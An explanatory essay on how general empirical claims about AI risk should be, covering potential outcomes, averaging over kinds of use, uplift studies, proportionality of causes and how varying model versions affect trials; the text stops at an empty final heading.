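# Choosing the right level of abstraction for empirical claims about AI risk

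## What a general claim about AI averages over

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is often summarized in very short claims, such as "Chatbots harm learning" or "LLMs increase misuse." Large language models (LLMs) are the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT, and misuse includes getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Both statements are aggregate claims, meaning they describe a whole class of things based on an average over its members. A claim's level of abstraction is how much detail it keeps about the system, user, task and setting, and these two keep almost none.

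Five questions bring the detail back, and each has several reasonable answers.

| | "Chatbots harm learning" | "LLMs increase misuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | A general chatbot, or a tutor that gives hints and withholds answers | A downloadable model without safeguards, or a consumer product that refuses some requests |
| Which users? | Schoolchildren, university students, adults retraining for work | A novice, a trained biologist, a professional fraudster |
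| Which task? | Practising algebra, drafting an essay | Writing a scam email, growing a virus in a laboratory |
| Compared with what? | A teacher, a textbook, no help at all | A search engine, an older model |
| With what outcome? | Marks on the homework, or on an exam without AI | Quiz answers, a finished laboratory step, actual attacks |

Choosing one answer from each row produces a claim that somebody could test. Different choices produce a different claim, possibly with the opposite answer. For example, a parent who believes that chatbots harm learning may be picturing a twelve-year-old who pastes in an essay question and hands in the output, while a parent who disagrees may be picturing an adult who asks for a fourth explanation of fractions. Both parents can be right, and more data on "chatbots" in general won't settle their disagreement.

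### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians have a standard definition of an effect, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomized experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to observational data. A student's exam score would be Y(1) after a term with a chatbot and Y(0) after the same term without it. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect of the chatbot on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She lives through only one of the two terms, so nobody ever sees both scores. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a comparison of the main frameworks in the field, describes the subject in these terms as a missing-data problem, because at least one of the two outcomes is missing for every person.

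Researchers therefore estimate averages. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated population, which is the difference between the population's mean score if everyone got the chatbot and its mean score if nobody did. A randomized controlled trial assigns the chatbot at random, so the two groups differ systematically only in whether they got it, and the difference between their mean scores estimates the average effect.

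An average effect does not show how much the effect varies between people. If a chatbot's average effect in a school is zero, it may have changed nothing for anybody, or half the students may have gained and the other half lost by the same amount. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns in its glossary that average effects of AI can be near zero while some subgroups see large gains or losses. A bigger trial does not fully solve this problem. Counting how many individuals gained and how many lost requires knowing how each person's outcome with the AI relates to their outcome without it, and as Wang and colleagues point out, even randomized experiments do not reveal that. A trial can, however, estimate the average effect within a group that shares some feature, such as novices or twelve-year-olds, which statisticians call a conditional average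 treatment effect.

### The same effects, a different average

An overall average is a weighted sum of the averages inside it. For kinds of use:

average effect = (share of use 1 × effect of use 1) + (share of use 2 × effect of use 2) + …

In a hypothetical example, students use one chatbot in two ways. Some treat it as a tutor and ask for hints and explanations, which raises their exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Others have it do the work for them, and their scores fall by 0.3 standard deviations.

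In a school where 70% of students use the chatbot as a tutor, the average effect is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.3) = +0.05. In a school where 40% do, it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.10. The headline from the first school would be that chatbots help learning, and the headline from the second would be that they harm it. The schools differ only in the share of students who use the chatbot as a tutor. If that share were 60%, the average effect would be zero, although neither use has zero effect.

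So two careful trials can contradict each other even if neither made a mistake. Enrolling ten times as many students at either school would only make that school's result more precise. The result can also change while the model stays the same, for instance because a teacher starts grading homework differently and students stop having the chatbot do it.

The example unrealistically treats each effect as fixed when the mix changes. Students choose how to use a chatbot, and those who ask for hints may be the ones who would have learned well anyway. If a school pushed everyone else to ask for hints, those students might gain less than 0.2. Comparing students who chose different ways of using the tool therefore gives weaker evidence than a trial that assigns how each student uses it.

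*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Forty-six physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions, with and without an LLM's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The researchers could count both kinds of change because the decisions were paired. A comparison of two separate groups would have shown only the net gain of about 12 percentage points. The gain also depends on the questions. The model was right on roughly 86% of the cases eligible for sampling. On a harder set, where it erred more often, physicians who used it the same way would presumably correct fewer wrong answers and give up more right ones.

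### A model, a product, a use and a society

In a general claim, "AI" can refer to at least four things, and much confusion comes from testing one and drawing conclusions about another.

Lawyers and engineers have trouble even distinguishing a model from a product. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary blurred nearly everywhere. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and an architecture (the structure that uses them), while a system is the model plus further components, including an interface. Similarly, under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only with additions such as a user interface. The distinction can affect liability. In a case Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted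 the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese app, of producing obscene material, reasoning that the app's own components had drawn the content out of the underlying model.

A product in this sense is what people open, which combines a model with standing instructions, filters and perhaps web search. A use is what a particular person does with the product. The next level is the spread of many uses through a society, which also affects people who never use the product. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) made most of these distinctions early on, with misinformation as their example. One can test whether a system produces false statements, whether the people who read them are misled, and whether trust in shared media declines. Weidinger and colleagues consider the first test critical but insufficient for judging safety, because harm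 depends on context that only the other two capture.

Test results for a model can differ from results for a product built on it. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence of how much, in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through both the public ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API) that software uses to send text to a model. They asked each question three times by each route, both with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses. Without search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and, on one benchmark, reversed which route was more accurate. The two routes also cited different sources, and the model often answered a question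 in one setting that it had refused in another. The gaps in accuracy between routes were small, 2 to 3 points, and the audit covered one company's product in one week. Still, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or the user, so a typical safety score measures the model and is weak evidence about the website.

The gap between a model and a person using it can be far larger. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the full scenario directly, the three models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, named relevant conditions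 more often than the people using the models. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing a course of action. Transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. In many conversations where the model did mention a relevant condition, the user left it out of the final answer.

Those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and their percentages should not be applied to current ones. The way questions are asked still affects newer models' scores, but not always in the same direction. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They averaged 63.6% when cases were posed in a constrained format and 70.1% with more lifelike, natural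 wording. An evaluator therefore can't estimate real-life performance by subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark score.

Between individual use and society, effects can shrink or change sign. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted successive AI coding tools. The developers' commits, which are saved bundles of code changes, rose by 180%. Projects rose by 50% and actual software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more numerous while total use of newly launched apps did not grow. The economists' explanation is that people still have to review and release the code, and that they became the bottleneck. Science may offer a case with opposite signs. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, an analysis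 of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while AI adoption narrows the range of topics that scientists study collectively by 4.63%. (Neither study randomized anyone, so some of the individual gain may reflect who takes up AI in the first place.)

The effects of AI on individuals need not add up to its overall effect. The standard potential-outcomes account assumes no interference, meaning that one person's outcome doesn't depend on whether others receive the treatment. This assumption can fail when apps compete for the same users or applicants compete for the same jobs. In misuse, attackers face defenders who may also have AI. A trial can therefore correctly measure how AI affects one attacker at a time without showing how it changes the number of successful attacks.

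### Uplift and three kinds of validity

Experiments that put people and AI systems together are often called human uplift studies. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines them as studies of how much access to an AI system, or use of it, affects human performance on a task relative to a control group. Most are randomized trials. Uplift is how much the system changes what people can do, relative to a stated comparison condition (whatever they have instead of the system).

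Paskov and colleagues note that the word "uplift" is misleading in one respect, because performance does not always go up. In one randomized trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, coding agents lowered experienced developers' productivity by 19%, whereas other studies of such tools found gains of 35 to 40%. Organisations also differ in what they mean by the word. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it broadly, for any gain in human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute's usage centres on bad actors. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that uplift is not well defined and is hard to turn into a measurement. It suggests that for a low-skilled attacker working alone, uplift might simply mean completing a procedure with limited, second-rate materials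 and no new equipment.

Whether a study supports a claim depends on the study's validity, which Paskov and colleagues divide into three kinds. Construct validity is how closely what the researchers did matches the ideas in their claim. A trial that records homework marks has weak construct validity for a claim about learning, and so does a trial of one chatbot for a claim about "AI assistance". Internal validity concerns cause and effect within the study. It is weaker if students in the control group secretly use a chatbot, because the two groups then differ less than the researchers think. External validity is the extent to which the effect would hold for other people, settings and outcomes.

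Randomization mainly protects internal validity. A general claim can fail on the other two kinds of validity even when the trial behind it is impeccable. *Principles and Guidelines* calls one version of this "a credible answer to the wrong question". Uplift studies face this risk in practice. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, all but one of them randomized trials. The median study had 110 participants, and the researchers had mostly recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

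Most of these problems are easier to fix before anyone collects data. A researcher first decides how general the claim has to be for the person who will act on it, then specifies the AI intervention and everything bundled with it, followed by the comparison condition and the outcome. Next, the researcher selects a sample of the systems, tasks and real uses that the claim should cover, measures how much effects differ across that sample, and only then words the result. Someone judging a finished claim, whether from a trial on learning or one on misuse, can ask about the same steps in the same order.

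## Deciding how general the claim should be

A very broad claim can work well if the things it covers have similar effects on the outcome. "Smoking causes lung cancer" covers every brand, tar level and number of cigarettes a day, and a person who acts on it will rarely go wrong. "Chatbots harm learning" is about as broad but works much worse, because the effects of chatbots on learning vary more.

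### When a broad cause has one effect

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a hypothetical example from medicine to explain the problem. Researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. But total cholesterol has two components, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, and different diets change the two in different proportions.

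| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Suppose a doctor asks how changing a patient's total cholesterol to medium would affect the patient's risk. The risk would be 10% if the patient reaches that level with high HDL and 80% with high LDL. The average risk in the example's population is about 48%, so the same change in total cholesterol could sharply lower or raise a patient's risk. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, because setting the broad variable doesn't determine the values of the components that affect the outcome.

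Neither observing people nor running a randomized trial would settle the question. Among people in the example whose total cholesterol is already medium, the average risk is about 61%, which is not the risk under either combination. A randomized trial would produce one number for whichever drug the researchers used, and the results would not show that another drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider that single number misleading. They would rather report both possibilities, answer "can't tell", or put probabilities on the different ways of reaching the target.

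The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, medium total cholesterol carries a 30% risk of heart disease whichever component is high, so doctors can discuss that risk in terms of the total alone. But HDL also causes another disease in the example, and the effect on that disease still depends on which component changes. A broad variable's effect can therefore be ambiguous for one outcome but not for another.

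"Hours of chatbot use" is a variable of this kind. The total may be all that a parent needs to know about screen time, but its effect on exam scores depends on what fills the hours. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out the mathematics for similar totals, such as years of education and calories eaten. For a student who uses a chatbot for hints and for finished answers, the simplest version is:

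effect of one more hour = (b₁ × d₁) + (b₂ × d₂), where d₁ + d₂ = 1

Here b₁ is the effect of an extra weekly hour of hints on her exam score, b₂ is the effect of an extra hour of answers, and d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the hours she spends on each. Suppose an extra hour of hints raises her score by 2 points and an extra hour of answers lowers it by 3. If she instead adds two hours of hints and drops one hour of answers, her total still rises by one hour, but her score rises by 7 points. Tsao and colleagues argue that any causal claim about a total presupposes some description of how the total's parts change, even if nobody states one.

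A student may also use an extra hour differently from the hours she already spends. If she mostly asks for hints, she may still use an extra hour on the night before a deadline to get answers. We therefore can't infer the effect of more access from usage logs that show 70% hints.

Studies without an experiment have a further difficulty. Economists often look for an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing how much of a treatment people get. A researcher might use chatbot outages to estimate the effect of hours of chatbot use on exam scores. Tsao and colleagues show that such an estimate weights each kind of use by how much the instrument changes it. If the outages mostly fall on evenings when students rush their homework, the estimate mostly describes rushed homework. It would correctly predict the effect of a new school policy if every kind of use had the same effect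 per hour, or if the policy changed the kinds of use in the same proportions as the outages did. Tsao and colleagues regard these conditions as contrived.

### Finding a category that fits the effect

Philosophers call the fit between a cause and its effect proportionality. Their standard example, which Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, is a pigeon named Sophie who has learned to peck at red targets and only red ones. When she is shown a scarlet target, she pecks. Yablo says she pecks because the target is red, rather than because it is scarlet or because it has some colour.

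James Woodward, a philosopher of science, distinguishes two ways to choose the wrong level of generality in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021). Sophie is a pigeon that pecks only at red targets. Saying that she pecks at coloured targets is false, since she ignores green ones, while mentioning only scarlet targets is true but omits that she would peck at crimson ones too. Yablo counts the claim about scarlet as false, but Woodward treats omission as a matter of degree, which seems more sensible for research. If students learn less with any chatbot that writes their essays, a report that blames one brand is still true of that brand, but it doesn't tell teachers whose students use another brand that the problem affects them too.

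Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's criteria favour explanations that are either too detailed or so abstract that they say almost nothing. Part of the objection concerns which options are contrasted. If the only options are scarlet and cyan, Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so this pair predicts her behaviour as well as "red" and "not red" do. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* replies that the claim about red is more informative, because it also implies what she will do with crimson and green. On this account, the best category is the broadest one whose members all have the same effect.

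Suppose a trial compares one chatbot with one textbook, and the chatbot group scores lower. The cause might be something peculiar to that product, something it shares with every chatbot that hands over answers, or something about chatbots in general. The result fits all three explanations equally well, and researchers can separate them only by testing other products.

Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt, Pietro Perona and others have turned a similar idea into a method for finding categories in data, which they call causal feature learning. Two detailed states of the world, x₁ and x₂, belong to the same category if bringing about either one gives every outcome y the same probability:

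P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂)) for every y

The "do" means that somebody sets x, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) tried the method on 36 years of weather data from the equatorial Pacific, with 13,140 maps of wind and as many of sea temperature. They did not tell the algorithm when El Niño, a warming of the ocean that recurs at irregular intervals, had occurred, but one of the four temperature categories it produced matched El Niño. About three-quarters of the maps in that category passed the usual threshold for El Niño, half a degree Celsius above normal in a reference region. When the researchers grouped the temperature maps by resemblance, without regard to the wind, no group matched El Niño.

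Similarly, anyone sorting chatbots can go by what is easy to see, such as the company or the style of writing, or by what happens to the people who use them. The second way is harder, and merging the wrong things brings back the cholesterol problem. In one case in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), setting a badly merged variable to a certain value produces an effect with probability 0.8 or zero, depending on a detail that the variable leaves out. Perfect categories are also rare. Chalupka and colleagues think that the conditions for an exact one almost never hold, so scientists who use broad variables must be assuming that they hold approximately. (Their own weather data were observational, so some of the distinctions they found may make no causal difference.)

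A category can fit the effect under some conditions but not others. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) therefore distinguishes proportionality from stability, which is whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) gives the example of Suzy breaking a bottle with a rock. Her throw would also have broken the bottle on another day, ten feet to the right, or in a different wind. If Billy had promised to throw a rock whenever Suzy scratched her nose, she could also break the bottle that way, but only while Billy was there.

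Some effects of AI probably resemble the nose-scratching example. If a school blocks chatbots on its network and exam scores rise, the result may depend on students having no phones and on teachers setting most of the work in class. Woodward notes that an unstable connection is easier to understand when we break it into more stable links, such as Billy's promise and the impact of his rock. Similarly, for a claim that releasing a model leads to more attacks, researchers can separately study whether people get usable instructions from the model and whether they manage to carry them out.

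Even stable averages can conflict when a case belongs to several categories. Suppose a tutoring program raises scores among fifteen-year-olds but lowers them among students with dyslexia, and no trial has enrolled enough dyslexic fifteen-year-olds to study them separately. A teacher with one such student has one sound average that favors the program and another that counts against it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises for all the leading interpretations of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency. The teacher can't solve it by using the narrowest category, because that category contains only this student and there is no data on it.

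### The case for broad claims

Much of the demand for broad claims comes from people who have to act on broad categories. A legislature cannot pass a new law for each model. A school's policy has to be short enough for teachers to remember, and teachers often can't tell which model a student has used. If a school can only allow chatbots or ban them, the right number for that choice is the average effect of chatbots as its students would use them, even though that average combines gains and losses. Students who would lose from a ban have a legitimate complaint, but a finer estimate would not give the school a third option.

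Narrow claims also go out of date. Bean and colleagues' percentages for three older models are now little use to a patient. Their broader finding, that people leave out important information when they describe their symptoms to a chatbot, is more likely to apply to the next model, although somebody has to check that it does.

Adding detail to a claim also quickly increases the data needed to support it. If each of the five questions about system, users, task, comparison and outcome has three possible answers, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Paskov and colleagues' median study had 110 participants, fewer than one for every two combinations. A claim qualified for every combination would also give anyone who disliked the evidence an easy excuse to dismiss it.

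David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo defend broad claims on more general grounds in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, on The Brains Blog. People say that smoking causes lung cancer, rather than that smoking at least 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years does. The longer claim contains more information, but a person deciding whether to smoke might not value the extra detail. Woodward replies that good broad variables often lose almost no relevant information. For instance, the temperature and pressure of a thin gas capture nearly everything about its molecules that matters for its other large-scale properties.

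Chatbots can give hints or finished answers, and these can plausibly have opposite effects on learning. A broad claim about how chatbots affect learning therefore needs Kinney and Lombrozo's defence, which is that the missing detail would not change what anybody does in the particular decision being made.

### A language with one word for transport

The best-known argument against broad claims about AI comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who in *AI Snake Oil* imagine a world whose only word for cars, buses, bicycles and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call their car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think the term "artificial intelligence" causes the same confusion. For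 example, it covers both ChatGPT and the software that banks use to assess loan applicants, which differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

The comparison is persuasive against arguments about "AI" as a whole, but less decisive against arguments about narrower classes such as LLMs. Real languages also have a general word for vehicles, and it is useful in a law that makes the driver of any motor vehicle stop at a red light, because the differences between a car and a truck don't matter there. The word's usefulness depends on the question, and it is nearly useless for questions about pollution.

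*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific version of the mistake in research that uses LLMs. When a model fails at a task, the task may be beyond all language models or only beyond that one. The model may also have the ability but refuse because of its safety training, or the researcher may have written a poor prompt. Researchers generalize too far if they take a failure caused by a bad prompt as proof that LLMs can't do the task. They can also make the opposite error and waste a lot of time rewriting prompts for a model that lacks the ability.

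Argyle and colleagues add that a single success can show that a capability exists, but a single failure doesn't show that it is absent. So the evidence a claim needs depends on its form as well as its breadth. One convincing demonstration can support "some available model can do this", but "LLMs can't do this" requires ruling out other explanations for failure, and "LLMs usually do this" requires a representative sample.

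### When to split a category

If exact categories hardly ever exist, researchers need a rule for how much difference to tolerate. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, base this rule on the decision that the categories will inform. In their invented example, the chance of dying before fifty is 2.6% for people who smoke Marlboros, 2.4% for people who smoke other brands and 0.1% for non-smokers. Exact causal feature learning would put Marlboros and other brands in separate categories because of the 0.2-point difference. It would also put dying before fifty and dying after ninety in the same category, because the two are equally likely within each of the three groups.

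Kinney and Watson instead merge options when doing so does not lower the best result the decision-maker can expect. They score each outcome by how much an imagined person values it. Not smoking then has an expected value of about 1,947, against 1,772 for Marlboros and 1,729 for other brands. Marlboros and other brands can form one category for this decision because neither is the best choice.

The same reasoning gives a way to calculate what a decision-maker loses by treating different systems alike. If the choice is to allow or ban each kind of chatbot, and a ban has an effect of zero, then:

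loss from one rule for all = (sum of each kind's share × its effect, counting only the kinds that help) − (the average effect, or zero if the average is negative)

Suppose half the chatbots on the market raise exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations and half lower them by 0.3. The average effect is −0.05, so a regulator that had to treat them all alike would do best to ban them, which would bring the average effect to zero. Banning only the harmful half would bring it to +0.10. If the effects were +0.2 and +0.1 instead, the regulator would allow both kinds and lose nothing by treating them alike. A school that could afford only one kind would still want to know which was better.

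A researcher should therefore split a category if three conditions hold:

1. The effects inside it differ enough to change a decision.
2. The decision-maker can act on the difference.
3. The data can show the difference.

A split that nobody can act on may still help to explain a result, but the decision then depends on the average effect across the mix of uses people will choose. A split that the data can't show is harder to handle, because a small study can miss a real difference. If the difference would matter, the researcher can follow Spirtes and Scheines's advice and either give the range of possible effects or say that nobody can tell yet. The next study should be designed to find out.

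People facing different decisions will need claims at different levels of abstraction. Woodward resists letting the choice of variables depend on the interests of particular people. That is reasonable for the laws of physics, but such dependence seems unavoidable when somebody will use the evidence to make a decision.

A national regulator writes rules for many suppliers and can't watch how each student uses a product, but it can require certain features, such as a default setting that gives school-age users hints rather than complete answers. Splitting chatbots by whether they give complete answers could therefore change its rules, while splitting them by brand or algebra chapter probably would not. The regulator needs a claim such as "Chatbots that give complete answers by default lower exam scores among secondary-school students", supported by trials of several products.

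A school buying an AI tutor has a short list of products, a known group of students and perhaps a year before it can switch. It wants a claim about one product, with the settings it will use, for the year groups it teaches. If the tutor's effects differ between year groups, the school can act on that if the supplier sells licences separately for each, but it can't do much about a difference between shy and confident students in the same class. If there is no trial of the exact product, the school has to use evidence about a wider category. It then faces the reference class problem, because the product may be both "a tutor that withholds answers" and "a chatbot for adults, adapted for children". A small trial in its own classrooms could help if the effects were large.

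A lab deciding whether to release a model needs the most detail about the system and often little about the users. It can change the safeguards and choose whether to host the model or let people download it, so it needs an estimate for each combination. If anyone can sign up, the lab can't treat trained biologists and novices differently, even with a separate estimate for each group, although a large effect in either group could be a reason to hold the model back. If the lab can check people's identities, it can use the separate estimates to decide who gets wider access. The lab's claim might be "With these safeguards, this model does not substantially help novices to carry out this procedure". The lab would not need to know whether LLMs in general increase misuse.

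### Properties instead of product names

Only the school's question is about a named product, and even the school has to rely on broader evidence. For most purposes it is better to classify systems by properties such as whether they give answers or hints, whether their safeguards are on, and how well they score on a stated capability test.

A company can replace the model behind a product, add web search or alter the standing instructions without changing the product's name. A finding about the name will then describe a system that no longer exists. The same model can also appear under several names. A property of the system, such as handing over answers, is more likely than the name to produce the effect, just as redness, and not the particular shade, makes Sophie peck. Claims about properties also let people apply old evidence to new systems. When a company releases a new tutor, people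 can check on the first day whether it hands over answers. If it does, they can make a reasonable first guess about its effects from earlier tutors that did.

A guess that a result extends to other systems with the same property can fail, because those systems may differ in other ways that matter. A tutor that withholds answers may give good hints or useless ones. "Safeguards on" can describe a model that refuses nearly every dangerous request or one that complies when a user rewords the request. Researchers therefore need to measure the properties they name. For example, they can record how often a tutor gives the full solution when students ask for it, which is better evidence than the supplier's description. Capability scores also become outdated, so "a highly capable model" means little without the name of the test, the score and the date.

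The product name still belongs in the records. Argyle and colleagues recommend that researchers report the model, the date they used it, the type of access, the settings and the full prompts. If a different property later turns out to matter, researchers can use those details to re-sort the old results.

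## Specifying the AI intervention

In a study of AI, the intervention is everything that one group receives and the other does not. Two people with "access to a chatbot" may have different models, instructions and amounts of practice. A researcher has to decide which of these factors to hold fixed, which to record and which to ignore.

### Consistency and hidden versions

The potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are hypothetical until some assumption connects them to data. Statisticians call that assumption consistency. If A is the treatment a person actually gets, then:

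Y = Y(a) if A = a

If a student used a chatbot this term and scored 64, her Y(1) is 64. As Wang and colleagues explain, this assumes that the treatment is well defined and that everyone gets it in the same form. Suppose the chatbot has two configurations, and the student would have scored 64 with one and 55 with the other. Then neither Y(1) nor the chatbot's effect on her has a single value.

Rubin's account of potential outcomes requires that a treatment have no hidden versions that would lead to different outcomes. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) illustrates this with surgery. If three surgeons at a hospital differ in skill, "surgery" is three treatments. Versions can matter for one outcome but not for another. The colour of a chatbot's window, for example, probably has no effect on exam scores, though it might affect how long people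 stay on the page.

Epidemiologists have argued for years about how much detail is enough when specifying an intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes one side's reasoning about obesity, which resembles the argument about total cholesterol. Exercise and liposuction may affect the risk of death differently, so a claim about deaths from obesity is vague until someone says how obesity would be reduced. The article objects that under this rule obesity and high blood pressure could no longer count as causes, although epidemiologists have long studied them successfully. In their *Authors' Reply* to critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) add that those who demand well-defined interventions have never made clear what an intervention is.

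No description of an intervention is complete, but a sensible rule is to add detail until all the versions that fit the description should give about the same outcome. This is easier for AI than for obesity, because researchers can copy software exactly and can run a small pilot when they are unsure whether a detail matters.

### What a trial estimates when versions vary

Epidemiologists call a treatment with several versions a compound treatment. A randomized trial of one still produces a valid number, which is an average over the versions that people happened to get. VanderWeele and Hernan write the effect as:

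E[Y(1, K₁)] − E[Y(0, K₀)]

E means the average over the population, K₁ is the version of the treatment each person would get if assigned to treatment, and K₀ is the version of the control condition each person would get if assigned to control. If the treatment has two versions, the first term weights the average outcome under each version by the share of people who would get it.

Suppose a trial tests whether a chatbot helps novices complete a network-security exercise. In the control group, 20% finish. With the original chatbot, 40% finish. Partway through the trial, the company tightens the chatbot's filters, and after that only 16% finish, because people waste time rewording refused requests. The effects of the two versions are therefore +20 and −4 percentage points.

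If three-quarters of the chatbot group took part before the change, 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 16% = 34% of them finish, and the measured effect is +14 points. If recruitment was slow and only a quarter took part before the change, 22% finish and the measured effect is +2 points. Neither number is the effect of either version of the chatbot. Both also have the wrong sign for future users, who will all get the version with tighter filters.

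VanderWeele and Hernan prove that researchers can estimate the overall effect of a treatment without knowing which version each person received. But they warn that "treatment is on average better than control" remains ambiguous, because it always refers to the way versions are currently assigned. A rarely used version of the control might be better than every version of the treatment.

An average over surgeons is the right quantity for a patient who can't choose her surgeon, or for a health service that can't send every patient to its best one. But an average over software configurations is of little use to a company that controls them, because it can give every user the best one on the same day. Users' skill is more like surgeons' skill, because a school can't give all its students the habits of its best chatbot user. The school needs an average over the habits they have.

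To compare versions, researchers need to know who got which one, and the groups have to be comparable. In the security trial, early volunteers may have been keener than late ones, so comparing the two periods could mislead. Assigning the versions at random would avoid this problem.

### What an AI intervention contains

At least eight parts of an AI intervention can change a study's result: the model snapshot, the system prompt, the tools, the safeguards, the interface, users' training, the time they have, and whether anyone permits or encourages them to use the AI.

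A snapshot is a fixed, dated copy of a model. A newer copy under the same name may solve problems the older one got wrong, or refuse requests the older one accepted. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can turn a model that solves homework into one that asks the student what she has tried. Tools such as web search or a program for running code can also help or hurt, as search did in Encarnación and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT.

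Safeguards such as refusals, filters and account bans matter most in misuse studies, where a trial of a model without them may be weak evidence about the public product. The interface matters because a tidy workspace could raise scores even without AI. Education researchers have long had a similar debate over whether learning improves because of a new medium or because of the teaching method that comes with it.

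The remaining parts concern people. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, one of whom, at an AI company, said that a complete novice would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A study that finds no effect after one afternoon therefore does not rule out a large effect after a month. Another practitioner complained that the reports AI companies publish with their models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail.

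Permission and encouragement are easy to overlook, but they affect how people use AI. A student who thinks that using a chatbot is cheating will use it less, and perhaps only to copy answers in a hurry. A researcher who pays people for every message will see more use than any school would. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes a similar point about breastfeeding. Mothers who start may continue for three months or stop sooner, and may also give other milk. If a programme gets more mothers to start, their mix of feeding patterns may differ from that of mothers who chose to start, and so may their infants' weights.

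Participants also usually know whether they have AI, so the measured effect of AI includes the effect of their expectations. Someone who expects the chatbot to be brilliant may check its answers less. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat this as a distortion or as a normal feature of using AI. It is a distortion in a study of what a model can do, but it is part of the intervention in a study of what happens when a company releases a product, because real users have expectations too.

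### Models that change during a study

Researchers running AI trials often have to worry that the model will change partway through, a problem that is rare in drug trials. Several of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed had little information about which version of a model their participants were using. One was designing a cybersecurity study when the publicly available models could run code and install Python tools. Later, the researchers began to see many more refusals from "the same exact model", and they could no longer get the earlier snapshot. The practitioner said that such an update during a three-month study would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

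According to Paskov and colleagues, the comparison between the groups may still be sound if an update reaches everyone at once, but the study then measures the effect of access to a changing system over a certain period. They consider internal validity to be at risk if participants have materially different versions at the same time.

VanderWeele and Hernan's result suggests that even with uneven updates, the difference between the groups is still a valid average effect of getting access, as long as researchers assigned access at random. But the researchers can't tell which version produced the effect, or predict how it will change when the mix of versions changes. This is a serious limitation for a lab deciding whether to release one particular model, but less serious for a school whose supplier will keep updating the product anyway.

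The practitioners' preferred remedy is for companies to keep a snapshot available for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and give researchers secure access to versions too sensitive to publish. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the companies' difficulties with these measures are probably under-reported. If companies don't cooperate, researchers can still detect updates, though not undo them, by asking the system the same questions every week and looking for changes in the answers.

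### Users who adapt to the model

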